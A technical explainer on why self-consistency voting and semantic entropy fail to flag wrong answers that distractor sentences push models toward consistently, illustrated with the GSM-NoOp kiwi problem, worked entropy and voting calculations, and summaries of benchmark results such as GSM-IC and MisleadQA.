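# Why self-consistency and semantic entropy miss systematic errors caused by distractor context

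## Distractors, and how repeated answers become a confidence score

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. Research on uncertainty estimation tries to give each answer a score that tracks how likely it is to be correct. A system can use this score to decide when to decline to answer, call on an outside check, pass the question to a stronger model or hand it to a person. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists these uses and compares 24 ways to compute the score without access to the model's internals.

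Many of these methods involve asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its word choice, and measuring how far the answers agree. Sampling agreement is the share of repeated answers to one fixed prompt that have the same meaning or the same final value. If nine answers in ten agree, people usually conclude that the model is confident and probably right. Self-consistency and semantic entropy are the two best-known methods of this kind.

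Each repeated answer is sampled with different randomness but from the same prompt, so a misleading sentence in the prompt is present every time. If it pushes most of the answers to the same wrong value, agreement is high even though the answer is wrong. How often this happens has to be measured. The sentence can also scatter the answers over many values, in which case low agreement reveals the error.

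### What counts as a distractor

A distractor is text added to a prompt that leaves the correct answer unchanged but can change the model's answer. People who build test sets check the first condition, which doesn't require running a model. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school word problems, inserted one sentence into each, and verified by hand that it did not affect the solution. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. The added sentence compares the age of Claire's father twenty years ago with Jessica's, but the correct answer for Jessica's age is still 24.

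Their templates vary three properties of the added sentence: whether it stays on the topic of the problem, whether it mentions people related to the characters, and whether its number is within a factor of ten of a number already in the problem or its solution. Combining these properties gave 58,052 test problems. Every added sentence is irrelevant, but an extra age in a problem about ages is harder to set aside than a stranger's shoe size, because it looks like something to calculate with.

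*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) gives a more useful example for thinking about repeated answers. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". How many kiwis does he have? Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. A solver who subtracts the five smaller ones gets 185.

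The kiwi problem comes from GSM-NoOp, a set of problems with added statements that look relevant but require no operation (hence "No-Op"). Accuracy on the set fell for every model tested, by over 65% for the worst affected. The paper shows one output for the kiwi problem from each of two models, OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B. Both subtract the five from Sunday's 88 and arrive at 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training data may have included similar problems in which such a remark did call for a subtraction. This is plausible, but they do not test it. The shared error in two quite different models is suggestive, but one output from each is not evidence of high sampling agreement because it doesn't show how often either model would repeat the error.

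Other distractors assert something false. In *CaliDist*, Jawad and Caragea (2026) deliberately add distractors in three styles to test whether a model changes its answer. An assertion attributes another answer to an authority ("Wikipedia claims the answer is ..."). A probe is only a question about whether the answer could be something else. Sample corruption puts a misleading cue in the material itself, for instance by appending "This sentence contradicts the premise" to a sentence that doesn't contradict it. In a kiwi problem, an assertion could be "The answer key gives 185".

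False text is more likely than irrelevant text to make repeated answers agree on the same error. A false assertion supplies the same wrong answer on every repetition, while irrelevant text supplies none, so the model may make many different mistakes. The kiwi remark falls somewhere between the two because it is true and names no answer, but there is one obvious way to misuse it.

Jawad and Caragea define a distractor a little differently, as something related to the task but either logically irrelevant or contrary to the model's initial reasoning. They build distractors from each label the model did not choose. When the model's first choice was wrong, one of those labels is correct, so some of the distractors point to the correct answer. This is harmless for their purpose, which is to measure how easily an answer changes, but it means that a change under their distractors is not always for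 the worse.

Whether a passage with a false claim counts as a distractor depends on the task. It is a distractor when the question is about the world, because the claim does not change the correct answer. If the model is instead asked to report what the passage claims, the passage does change the correct answer, and repeating the claim is not an error.

"Distractor" has two other common meanings in related work, neither of which refers to text added to the question. In educational testing, a distractor is a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) uses the word for alternative answers that the model itself generates for comparison with the answer being evaluated.

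### Self-consistency

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Before the draw, a setting called temperature (T) sharpens or flattens the probabilities by making each one proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the model's raw score for that token. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as T approaches zero. A random seed determines the draws, so two runs on the same prompt with different seeds can diverge at any token. In a worked solution, an early difference may lead to a different final number.

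Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, put this randomness to use. They show the model a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before the answer, and then sample a number of solutions to the new question, 40 in their main experiments, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model. A simple parser discards the reasoning and keeps what follows the words "The answer is", which for arithmetic means the first number. With final answers a₁ to aₘ in hand, the method returns the most common one:

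â = the value of a that maximizes Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a],

where the bracket counts 1 for each sample that ends in a. The sampling agreement is that count divided by m.

Suppose a model answers the kiwi problem ten times, and nine solutions end in 185 and one in 190 (these answers are invented). The parser extracts the final numbers, and self-consistency returns the most common one, 185, with an agreement of 0.9. The procedure doesn't check the reasoning, so the needless subtraction that all nine solutions share doesn't lower the agreement score.

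The vote relies on Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do. This holds well enough on ordinary problems to make the vote very useful. On GSM8K, it raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for the solution gave 74.1%, no better than plain counting.

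Wang and colleagues move from a vote to a confidence score in one paragraph of their paper. They report that on GSM8K, the share of samples that agreed with the returned answer was highly correlated with accuracy, and they conclude that low agreement can serve as a sign that the model has low confidence. This cautious claim covers only low agreement. Treating high agreement as a sign that the answer is right also requires that wrong solutions rarely share a cause. A correlation over the whole benchmark does not show whether that holds for a particular group of problems, such as those with a tempting extra number.

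### Semantic entropy

Self-consistency needs final answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or option letters. Free text is harder to compare because different strings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", can have the same meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy to address this. Entropy is zero when all the probability lies on one outcome and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. In the paper's example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with three strings, at probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the strings are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the entropy is 0.94. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, but the first two have the same meaning, so semantic entropy, which is computed over meanings, is only 0.33.

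*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presents the version of semantic entropy that most people now use.

1. Sample ten answers to the prompt at temperature 1, changing only the random seed, and record the probability of each. Sample one more answer at temperature 0.1; this is the answer under judgment.
2. Group the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. A second language model makes that judgment. Each new answer needs comparing with only one member of each existing group, and starts a group of its own if it matches none.
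3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and divide by the total so that the groups sum to one.
4. Compute H = −Σ p(c) log p(c) over the groups c.

Before the third step, the method averages each answer's log-probability over its tokens, because a long answer would otherwise look improbable just because it is long. Farquhar and colleagues note that this correction has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

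The grouping step can go wrong. Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against 300 hand-labeled outputs and found it right in 92.7% of cases on one question set and 95.5% on another. Grouping too strictly splits one meaning in two and makes the entropy too high. In an example from the 2024 paper, answers with only a year and answers with the full date ended up in separate groups. This is a minor problem for the kiwi question, because "185 kiwis" and "Oliver has 185 in total" clearly entail each other, and grouping only requires comparing the numbers.

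Many commercial models do not reveal token probabilities. For these, Farquhar and colleagues offer a count-based variant, which they call discrete semantic entropy. It replaces the summed probability of a group with the share of the samples that fell into it, and they report that it performs about as well. With nine answers of 185 and one of 190, and natural logarithms, it gives

H = −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.33.

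The probability-weighted version also uses the length-adjusted probability of each answer. Suppose this is 0.8 for each of the nine answers and 0.6 for the answer of 190. The groups then sum to 7.2 and 0.6. Dividing by the total of 7.8 gives 0.92 and 0.08, so H is 0.27. The two versions give slightly different values, but both are low on a scale that runs from 0 to 2.30 for ten samples (the natural logarithm of ten, reached when every answer differs), and a low value is taken for confidence.

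The Paris example, where nine tenths of the probability lay on the right answer, gave the same value. The table compares four invented batches of ten answers. The answer 146 comes from forgetting to double Friday's kiwis, and 195 comes from adding the five small ones.

| Final answers in ten samples | Most common answer | Sampling agreement | Count-based semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 nine times, 185 once | 190 (correct) | 0.9 | 0.33 |
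| 185 nine times, 190 once | 185 (wrong) | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 185 ten times | 185 (wrong) | 1.0 | 0 |
| 185 four times, 190 three times, 146 twice, 195 once | 185 (wrong) | 0.4 | 1.28 |

The batch with nine answers of 185 is a concentrated error, one in which most samples give the same wrong answer. Both methods score it the same as the batch with nine correct answers. A batch with ten answers of 185 scores even better. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this extreme case a self-consistent error. In the paper's experiments, an answer qualifies if it is wrong and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning as the greedy answer. The batch spread over four values is a scattered error. Self-consistency also returns 185 for that batch, but with an agreement of 0.4, and any sensible threshold on either score would flag it.

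Two technical points limit how far published entropies can be compared. Kuhn and colleagues (2023) estimated the entropy by averaging −log p over the groups, counting each group once, whereas the 2024 method weights each group by its probability. For a split of 0.9 and 0.1, the 2023 formula gives 1.20 and the 2024 formula gives 0.33, so a threshold from one paper can't be used in the other. The second point concerns the count-based variant. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared it with an entropy computed from 100 samples and token probabilities. They found that at ten samples it underestimates this reference on average, because ten samples miss some of the rarer meanings. Under a simple model of how common the different meanings are, they expect ten samples to miss at least one whenever there are more than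 four. This bias hinders error detection because it makes the model look more confident. It is separate from the problem of concentrated errors, and more samples would correct it.

Self-consistency scores the answer that won the vote, while semantic entropy scores the prompt and applies that score to a separate low-temperature answer that was not among the grouped samples. Both methods usually score the same answer, because the low-temperature answer tends to be the most common one.

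### Grading a confidence score

Researchers want a confidence score to rank correct answers above wrong ones and to match how often answers with that score are correct.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For example, suppose three correct answers have agreements of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If a distractor turns the wrong answer at 0.7 into a self-consistent error with an agreement of 1.0, that error outranks all three correct answers. Only three of the six pairs are then in the right order,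 and the AUROC falls to 0.5. The calculation for entropy is the same with the order reversed, because low entropy means high confidence.

A score can also have a high AUROC and fail on every concentrated error. Suppose one wrong answer in ten in a test set is a concentrated error that ranks above every correct answer, and the other nine rank below every correct answer. The AUROC is then 0.9, which would be an excellent published result. How well an AUROC measures performance on distractors therefore depends on which errors the test set contains.

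Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at each confidence level. Wang and Zhang give the example that about 80% of answers with confidence 0.8 should be correct. If a model answers fifty questions with an agreement of 0.8 but gets only twenty-five right, the agreement is overconfident by 0.3. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers with similar confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

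Good ranking and good calibration do not imply each other. A score that gives 0.7 to every answer is perfectly calibrated on a test where 70% of the answers are correct, and has an AUROC of 0.5. Halving every value of a well-calibrated score ruins the calibration but does not change the AUROC. Semantic entropy can rank answers as it stands, but it is not a probability, so calibrating it requires mapping entropies to confidence levels.

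Three other confidence scores are alternatives to sampling agreement. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the tokens it generates, either for the whole sequence or for the final answer alone. Stated confidence, or verbalized confidence, is a level the model writes when asked, such as "Confidence: 0.78". P(True) is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when the prompt asks whether a proposed answer is correct.

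### The errors semantic entropy was built to find

Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning "sensitive to irrelevant details such as random seed". For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and at other times G12D, under identical instructions. They distinguish confabulations from three other kinds of failure that can look the same to a reader. A model may be consistently wrong because its training data contained a common misconception, it may produce falsehoods because training rewarded them, or it may fail systematically in reasoning or generalization. They state that the method does not help when outputs are systematically bad, and that such errors need separate treatment.

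Tan and colleagues complain that consistency methods "implicitly equate consistency with correctness." This is a fair description of how people use the score, but not of what this paper says. For example, people leave out the paper's caveat when they build a dashboard that marks low-entropy answers as reliable.

How much this caveat matters depends on how common systematic errors are. Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations are one of the main kinds of error in practice. Their evidence is that semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, and beat a trained classifier that can in principle detect other kinds of error too. The inference is reasonable for the conditions of the test, which used models such as LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B and withheld the context passages that come with some of the question sets. When given the passages,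 the models made too few errors to study. The result therefore provides little evidence about prompts that contain extra text, such as distractors.

Under the definition of a confabulation, an answer is arbitrary if it is sensitive to an irrelevant detail. A remark about the size of five kiwis is such a detail, so a model that answers 190 without the remark and 185 with it has given an arbitrary answer. The procedure doesn't test for this sensitivity, because it varies only the seed and keeps the remark in the prompt for all ten samples. Jawad and Caragea make the same criticism of self-consistency: it tests an answer against the model's own randomness and never against a challenge from outside. Farquhar and colleagues themselves suggest rephrased inputs and counterfactual scenarios as extensions of their method.

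## Why agreement stays high when a distractor favors one wrong answer

Some prompts contain both a question q and a distractor d, as in the kiwi problem with its remark about the five smaller kiwis. With the model and sampling settings fixed, each possible final answer a to such a prompt has some probability p(a | q, d). A sampled solution may pass through many intermediate steps, but its final answer is one draw from this distribution, so ten solutions with different seeds give ten independent draws.

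The share of m draws that end in answer a has mean p(a | q, d) and variance p(a | q, d) × (1 − p(a | q, d)) / m. As m grows, the variance shrinks toward zero and the shares converge to the probabilities. Agreement on the most common answer therefore converges to the largest probability, and count-based semantic entropy converges to the entropy of the whole distribution. Neither measure depends on which answer is correct.

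More samples therefore remove one kind of error and leave another. Suppose the remark has raised the probability of 185 to 0.90, and someone reads the share of samples ending in 185 as the probability that 185 is right. That probability should be 0, because the answer is 190. The expected squared error of the reading is

0.90² + (0.90 × 0.10) / m.

The second term is sampling noise. The total is 0.90 with one sample, 0.819 with ten, and 0.810 with a thousand. The remaining 0.81 is bias, which taking more samples does not reduce.

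The shape of the distribution that samples come from, rather than dependence between the samples, appears to limit majority voting. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyzed a log in which a small Llama model attempted each of 500 competition math problems 256 times per session, in five separate sessions. A problem's success rate barely changed from one session to the next (the estimated correlation was 0.0007), so the samples behaved like independent draws.

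Bay and Yearick also prove that a vote converges on the most probable answer, right or wrong. If that answer is wrong but the model sometimes produces the correct one, then as samples accumulate, the vote's accuracy approaches zero while the chance that at least one sample is correct approaches one. The vote converges faster when γ, the gap between the two largest probabilities, is larger. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound that covers ordinary temperature sampling. With K samples and n possible answers, the vote returns the most probable answer with probability at least 1 − (n − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2). If the wrong answer, 185, has probability 0.90 and two rivals have 0.05 each, twenty samples produce a wrong vote with probability at least 0.998. The guarantee is weaker, at 0.985, for a right vote when the correct answer has probability 0.80 and two rivals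 have 0.10 each.

### Three answer distributions for the kiwi problem

The table gives three invented distributions. The clean case has no distractor, and its wrong answers come from forgetting to double Friday's kiwis (146) or doubling Saturday's instead (218). The other two cases have a distractor. Entropy is in nats, which use natural logarithms. The last two columns are for batches of ten samples, with ties in the vote broken at random.

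| Case | Probabilities of the final answers | Entropy | Vote returns 190 | At least seven of ten agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 190: 0.80; 146: 0.10; 218: 0.10 | 0.64 | over 99% | 88% |
| Scattered | 190: 0.40; four wrong answers: 0.15 each | 1.50 | 69% | 5.5% |
| Concentrated | 185: 0.90; 190: 0.05; 195: 0.05 | 0.39 | under 0.1% | 99% |

The concentrated case has the lowest entropy of the three, so it looks safer than the clean one. The probability that all ten samples give the wrong answer, 185, is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. In the clean case, the probability that all ten give the right answer, 190, is 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11. If the two kinds of prompt were equally common, a unanimous batch would be about three times as likely to be wrong as right.

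Suppose a team sets its threshold on clean questions and accepts an answer when at least seven of ten samples agree. On the kiwi problem, this rule accepts 88% of the clean batches, nearly all of them correct, and 99% of the concentrated batches, nearly all of them wrong. It rejects almost every scattered batch, although the vote would have returned the correct answer in 69% of those. Requiring all ten samples to agree makes the filter worse, because it keeps only 11% of the clean batches but 35% of the concentrated ones. An entropy cutoff has the same problem, since any cutoff high enough to accept the clean problem's entropy of 0.64 also accepts the concentrated version's 0.39.

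Voting over ten samples instead of taking one raises accuracy from 40% to 69% when the errors scatter, but lowers it from 5% to almost zero when they concentrate on one answer. A hundred samples of the concentrated prompt would include the correct answer, 190, at least once with probability 0.99, but the vote would still return 185.

Much of self-consistency's success on real problems depends on wrong answers being scattered. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that an answer with only 20% of the samples can win if the other 80% all differ, and that identical wrong answers are the worst case. In Bay and Yearick's log of 500 problems, the vote leveled off at 45% correct after about 64 samples, but the correct answer had more than half of the samples on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems that the model usually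 got wrong, where the wrong answers were too divided to win. When a distractor concentrates the wrong answers on one value, that value can outvote the correct answer.

### Why some distractors gather the errors

A calculation shows when to expect each pattern. Let u be the share of sampled solutions that use the distractor, and assume the rest ignore it and give each answer with the same probability as they would without it. If there is only one tempting way to misuse the text, such as subtracting the five, all of u goes to 185. If there are four equally tempting ways that lead to different wrong answers, each of those answers gets u/4.

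With u = 0.5, the correct answer, 190, keeps half of its clean probability of 0.80 in both versions, or 0.40. If the text can be misused in four ways, each resulting wrong answer has a probability of 0.125, so 190 still wins a large enough vote. If it can be misused in only one way, 185 has a probability of 0.50 and 190 loses. Individual samples are equally accurate in the two versions, and only the result of the vote differs. A single wrong answer overtakes 190 once u exceeds 0.44, whereas four equally likely ones need u to exceed 0.76. Just above that second threshold, each of the four still has only about 19% of the samples, and this low agreement signals a possible error.

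High agreement on a wrong answer thus requires both a large u and a single way of going wrong. At u = 0.5 with only one way of going wrong, the entropy is 1.01 nats and the seven-of-ten rule usually rejects the batch. At u = 0.9, the probability is 0.90 for 185 and 0.08 for 190, which is close to the concentrated case in the table.

Both conditions depend on the distractor's content. A false statement of the answer and the kiwi remark each favor one mistake. A stranger's shoe size supplies a number but no operation, so solutions that use it may add it, subtract it or multiply by it. Text that only lengthens the prompt causes occasional slips but favors no particular wrong answer. Changing the seed affects which solutions misuse the text but not how likely each is to do so.

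*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested which wrong answers models choose when the context suggests one. Each of its 959 multiple-choice questions has a correct answer, three wrong answers and an option to abstain. A misleading context supports one of the wrong answers, called the lure. For example, if the question asks for California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015, one context falsely gives the 2016 wage as the wage on that date. Another states the 2016 wage correctly, with its date, but this is irrelevant to the question.

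The researchers tested six open-weight models on questions that each had answered correctly without any context. With the false context alone, the models chose the lure 75.4% of the time. With the true but irrelevant context, they chose the lure 29.3% of the time and the other two wrong answers only 1.7% of the time combined, so about 94% of their wrong choices went to the answer that the context had supplied. OLMo-2-13B alone accounts for a good part of the 29.3%, because it chose the lure on 72.8% of its questions, while the other five models averaged 20.6%.

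A separate check on 200 of the questions suggests that models use such a context partly because they misjudge it as applicable. They chose the lure 66% of the time when they had judged the irrelevant context applicable, and 20% of the time when they had judged it inapplicable. So u is lower when models recognize the mismatch, but it remains well above zero.

This is good evidence that errors tend to be the same wrong answer. It is weaker evidence that repeated samples would agree, because the lure was on the list of options and each model gave one greedy answer per prompt. If the lure is the most likely option, the greedy answer is the same whether the lure has 40% of the probability or all of it.

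*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) measured uncertainty more directly and found that misleading context can produce wrong answers with high certainty. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated uncertainty of these wrong answers was lower than that of its correct answers without context. Likewise, in the invented cases, uncertainty is lower in the concentrated case than in the clean one.

*LODESTAR* (2026) considers systems that generate a candidate answer from each of several retrieved passages and keep the one with the lowest entropy. The entropy of the first answer token averaged 1.22 nats for candidates from misleading passages and 1.33 for the others, so the rule tends to favor the misleading ones. But the gap is small, and 1.22 nats is far above the near-zero entropy of a self-consistent error.

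### Whether a higher temperature helps

If we treat the whole answer as a single token, a higher temperature flattens the overly sharp peak in the concentrated case but leaves the wrong answer most likely. Temperature T replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 2, this means taking square roots, so probabilities of 0.90 for the wrong answer and 0.05 for each of two others become 0.949, 0.224 and 0.224. Dividing by their total of 1.396 gives about 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16. The wrong answer stays most likely at every finite temperature, because raising positive numbers to the same positive power never changes their order.

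Entropy rises in both cases, from 0.39 to 0.85 in the concentrated case and from 0.64 to 0.97 in the clean case, so the wrong answer still looks safer than the right one. The increase would put the concentrated case above some cutoffs, but a team that wants to keep accepting clean answers has to raise its cutoff, which lets the error through again. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) states that, in general, more varied samples help the vote only if they lift the correct answer above every competitor, and that they can also push the correct answer further down.

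But temperature acts on every token of a worked solution, so it can change which final answer is most likely. Suppose that at T = 1 a solution starts by either subtracting the five kiwis (probability 0.6) or ignoring them (0.4), and that subtracting them requires an extra step that succeeds with probability 0.9. If everything else is certain, 185 has a probability of 0.54 and 190 has 0.40. At T = 2, the probabilities of subtracting and ignoring the kiwis become 0.55 and 0.45, and the extra step succeeds with probability 0.75. The probability of 185 falls to 0.41, and 190 becomes the more likely answer at 0.45.

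A strongly concentrated error is harder to overturn by raising the temperature. If the choice to subtract and the extra step each have probability 0.95, the wrong answer 185 has probability 0.90 at T = 1 and still leads by 0.66 to 0.19 at T = 2. The example leaves out that a high temperature can also introduce errors in the steps leading to the correct answer.

Only testing can show whether real models behave more like the first example or the second. Bay and Yearick describe such a test but have not run it. It would use at least 200 problems, with at least 256 samples per problem at each of several settings for temperature and prompt variety. They predict that settings which spread the answers more will make the vote more accurate.

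Temperature also changes how many errors count as self-consistent. In the one-token version, the concentrated kiwi error yields fifteen identical wrong answers with probability 0.91 at T = 0.5, the temperature Tan and colleagues use. The probability falls to 0.21 at T = 1 and 0.003 at T = 2.

Other settings matter too. Farquhar and colleagues sample at T = 1, but at each step they keep only the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. If 185 alone has 0.90, the model can't produce anything else, and the entropy is zero. They report that their method is not particularly sensitive to such details, which may well hold for the errors they studied. For concentrated errors, though, counts from studies with different settings are not comparable.

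### Entropy and distance from the truth

Entropy measures how widely a model's answers spread, which is a different quantity from how far they lie from the truth. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define both in their work on ambiguous questions. They compare the model's distribution p with p*, the distribution of true answers, and split the cross-entropy between them into two parts:

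cross-entropy(p*, p) = entropy(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

The entropy of p* measures the ambiguity of the question, such as when several drugs are correct answers to a question about treating a disease. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and here it represents the model's error. The kiwi problem has one correct answer, so the entropy of p* is zero and the divergence reduces to −log p(correct).

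By this formula, the clean case is 0.22 from the truth, the scattered case 0.92 and the concentrated case 3.00. The concentrated case has the lowest entropy of the three, even though it is the furthest from the truth.

No score that depends only on the answer distribution can recover this distance. If Oliver had thrown away the five small kiwis, 185 would be correct. In that case, a model that gave 185 with probability 0.90 and two other answers with probability 0.05 each would have the same entropy as before, but its distance from the truth would be 0.11 instead of 3.00.

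Semantic entropy nevertheless works well on many ordinary questions, and Tomov and colleagues offer an explanation. When a question has one correct answer, high entropy forces a large distance, because if no answer has much probability, neither does the correct one. In the scattered case the largest probability is 0.40, so the distance is at least 0.92 whichever answer is correct. Low entropy comes with a weaker guarantee. It means that most of the probability is on one answer, and the distance is small if that answer is right and large if it is wrong. Tomov and colleagues can only bound how often the distance is large:

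P(distance ≤ −log γ, given low entropy) ≥ 1 − L / (−log(1 − γ) × P(low entropy)).

In this formula, γ is the smallest probability the top answer can have when the entropy is below the cutoff (not the gap from the voting bound), and L is the model's average distance from the truth over all questions. A cutoff of 0.42 nats corresponds to a γ of 0.85. If 70% of questions fall below this cutoff and L is 0.3, at least 77% of the low-entropy answers are close to the truth. If L is 1.0 instead, the guaranteed share drops to 25%.

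The guarantee therefore depends on how well the model does on the questions in use. Distractors that turn correct answers into confident errors raise L, so a value of L measured on clean questions no longer applies. This seems to me the theorem's most useful contribution to the problem of distractors, although the theorem is meant to explain why entropy succeeds.

 

The measurements are consistent with this explanation. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with one correct answer each, semantic entropy scored a wrong answer higher than a right one in 73% to 91% of pairs, depending on the model. Results are much worse where confident errors are common. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied semantic entropy to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the figure was only 58% (an AUROC of 0.58). Wrong answers had higher entropy on average (0.115 against 0.060),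 but the two groups overlapped too much for the score to be of much use.

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) isolates the questions on which all samples had the same meaning. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5, and in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. Tan and colleagues built test sets in which every wrong answer was a self-consistent error. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on these sets, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on sets where none of the wrong answers were self-consistent errors. One would expect a value below 0.5 from the kiwi distributions, because semantic entropy rates a wrong answer that never varies as more certain than a correct answer that varies a little.

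None of these three tests added distractors to the questions. They show that confident errors occur and that entropy misses them, but not that distractors cause these errors. Tan and colleagues do not determine the causes, but they mention misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training as possible causes.

A distractor that shifts every sample the same way is a limiting case, in which u is 1 and there is only one way to go wrong. Real distractors can fall anywhere between this case and one where the wrong answers are widely scattered, and the derivation can't predict where a particular distractor will fall. Finding out requires sampling the same problem many times with and without the distractor and counting how often the wrong answers coincide, which is the subject of *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026). Comparing several contexts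 would also separate the uncertainty within each prompt from the uncertainty between prompts, which repeated samples of one prompt cannot do.

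## Math problems: when distractors scatter answers and when they concentrate them

The strongest evidence that distractors scatter a model's answers comes from Shi and colleagues (2023), who sampled 20 answers to each distracted problem and took the most common one. This recovered most of the accuracy lost to the distractors. Later tests are less reassuring, especially when the added text makes one mistake more likely than the others or directly suggests a wrong answer.

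### Irrelevant sentences in grade-school problems

The test set, GSM-IC (for "irrelevant context"), consists of many versions of 100 easy problems, each version with one irrelevant sentence added. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve without the added sentence, and 60 of the 100 take just two steps. To limit the cost, they tested a random sample of 4,000 versions. Their main model was code-davinci-002, from OpenAI's GPT-3 family.

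They compared a single greedy answer with a majority vote over 20 samples at temperature 0.7, for four prompting methods. Chain-of-thought prompting shows the model an example problem with a step-by-step solution. Least-to-most prompting uses an example that splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order. Program prompting has the model write a short Python program. Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting gives no example and only adds "Let's think step by step". The table shows the percentage of problems each method solved.

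| Prompting method | Clean, greedy | Clean, vote | Distractor, greedy | Distractor, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0 | 96.0 | 72.4 | 88.1 |
| Least-to-most | 94.0 | 99.0 | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| Program | 83.0 | 91.0 | 54.4 | 74.6 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 44.0 | 76.0 | 29.0 | 64.3 |

Voting added one point to chain-of-thought accuracy on the clean problems and almost 16 points on the distracted ones. Part of this difference arises because chain of thought missed only five of the 100 clean problems, so it had little room to improve. On the 4,000 distracted problems, the greedy answer was wrong on about 1,104 and the vote on only about 476. So on at least 628 problems with a wrong greedy answer, the correct answer was the most common one among the samples. This would hardly ever happen if the distractor had moved most of the probability to one wrong answer.

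With both chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting, at least one of the 20 samples was also correct on 99.7% of the problems. All 20 were wrong on only about 12 of the 4,000 problems, so there were at most about 12 self-consistent errors, which require every sample to be wrong. If the correct answer had a probability of 0.05, as in the invented concentrated case of the kiwi problem, all 20 samples would miss it 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At most about 33 problems can have been that concentrated, since 36% of 33 is 12.

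Milder concentration is harder to rule out. Suppose on each of the 476 problems where the chain-of-thought vote failed, the correct answer had a probability of 0.17 and a single wrong answer had the other 0.83. Twenty samples would then miss the correct answer on about 11 of these problems (2.4%), which fits the published figure. Yet the average agreement on the wrong answer would be 0.83, enough to pass the seven-of-ten rule in most cases. The results include the outcome of each vote but not the winning share, so they do not show how confident the remaining errors looked. Choosing easy base problems also favors a high figure, because it removed the problems the model could not solve even without a distractor.

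A stricter measure counts a base problem as solved only if the method gets every tested version of it right. By this measure, even the best combination, least-to-most prompting with a vote, solved 45% of the base problems. On each of the other 55 problems, all of them easy, at least one irrelevant sentence led the vote to a wrong answer. The vote still got most versions of these problems right. It failed on about 264 versions in total, an average of about five of the forty versions of each problem.

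In one published failure, a model gave three different wrong answers to the same problem. Maria buys bars of soap that cost $8 and last two months each, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. The correct answer is $48. The problem also includes an irrelevant sentence about her neighbor, who buys a new shampoo and moisturizer every ten months. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96. With least-to-most prompting, it assumed that Maria buys soap every ten months and, after two more mistakes, answered $960. Its Python program multiplied 2 by 12 instead of dividing 12 by 2, and printed 192. Only the $960 answer uses the distractor's number. In the other two solutions, the distractor seems to have disrupted the reasoning without becoming part of it.

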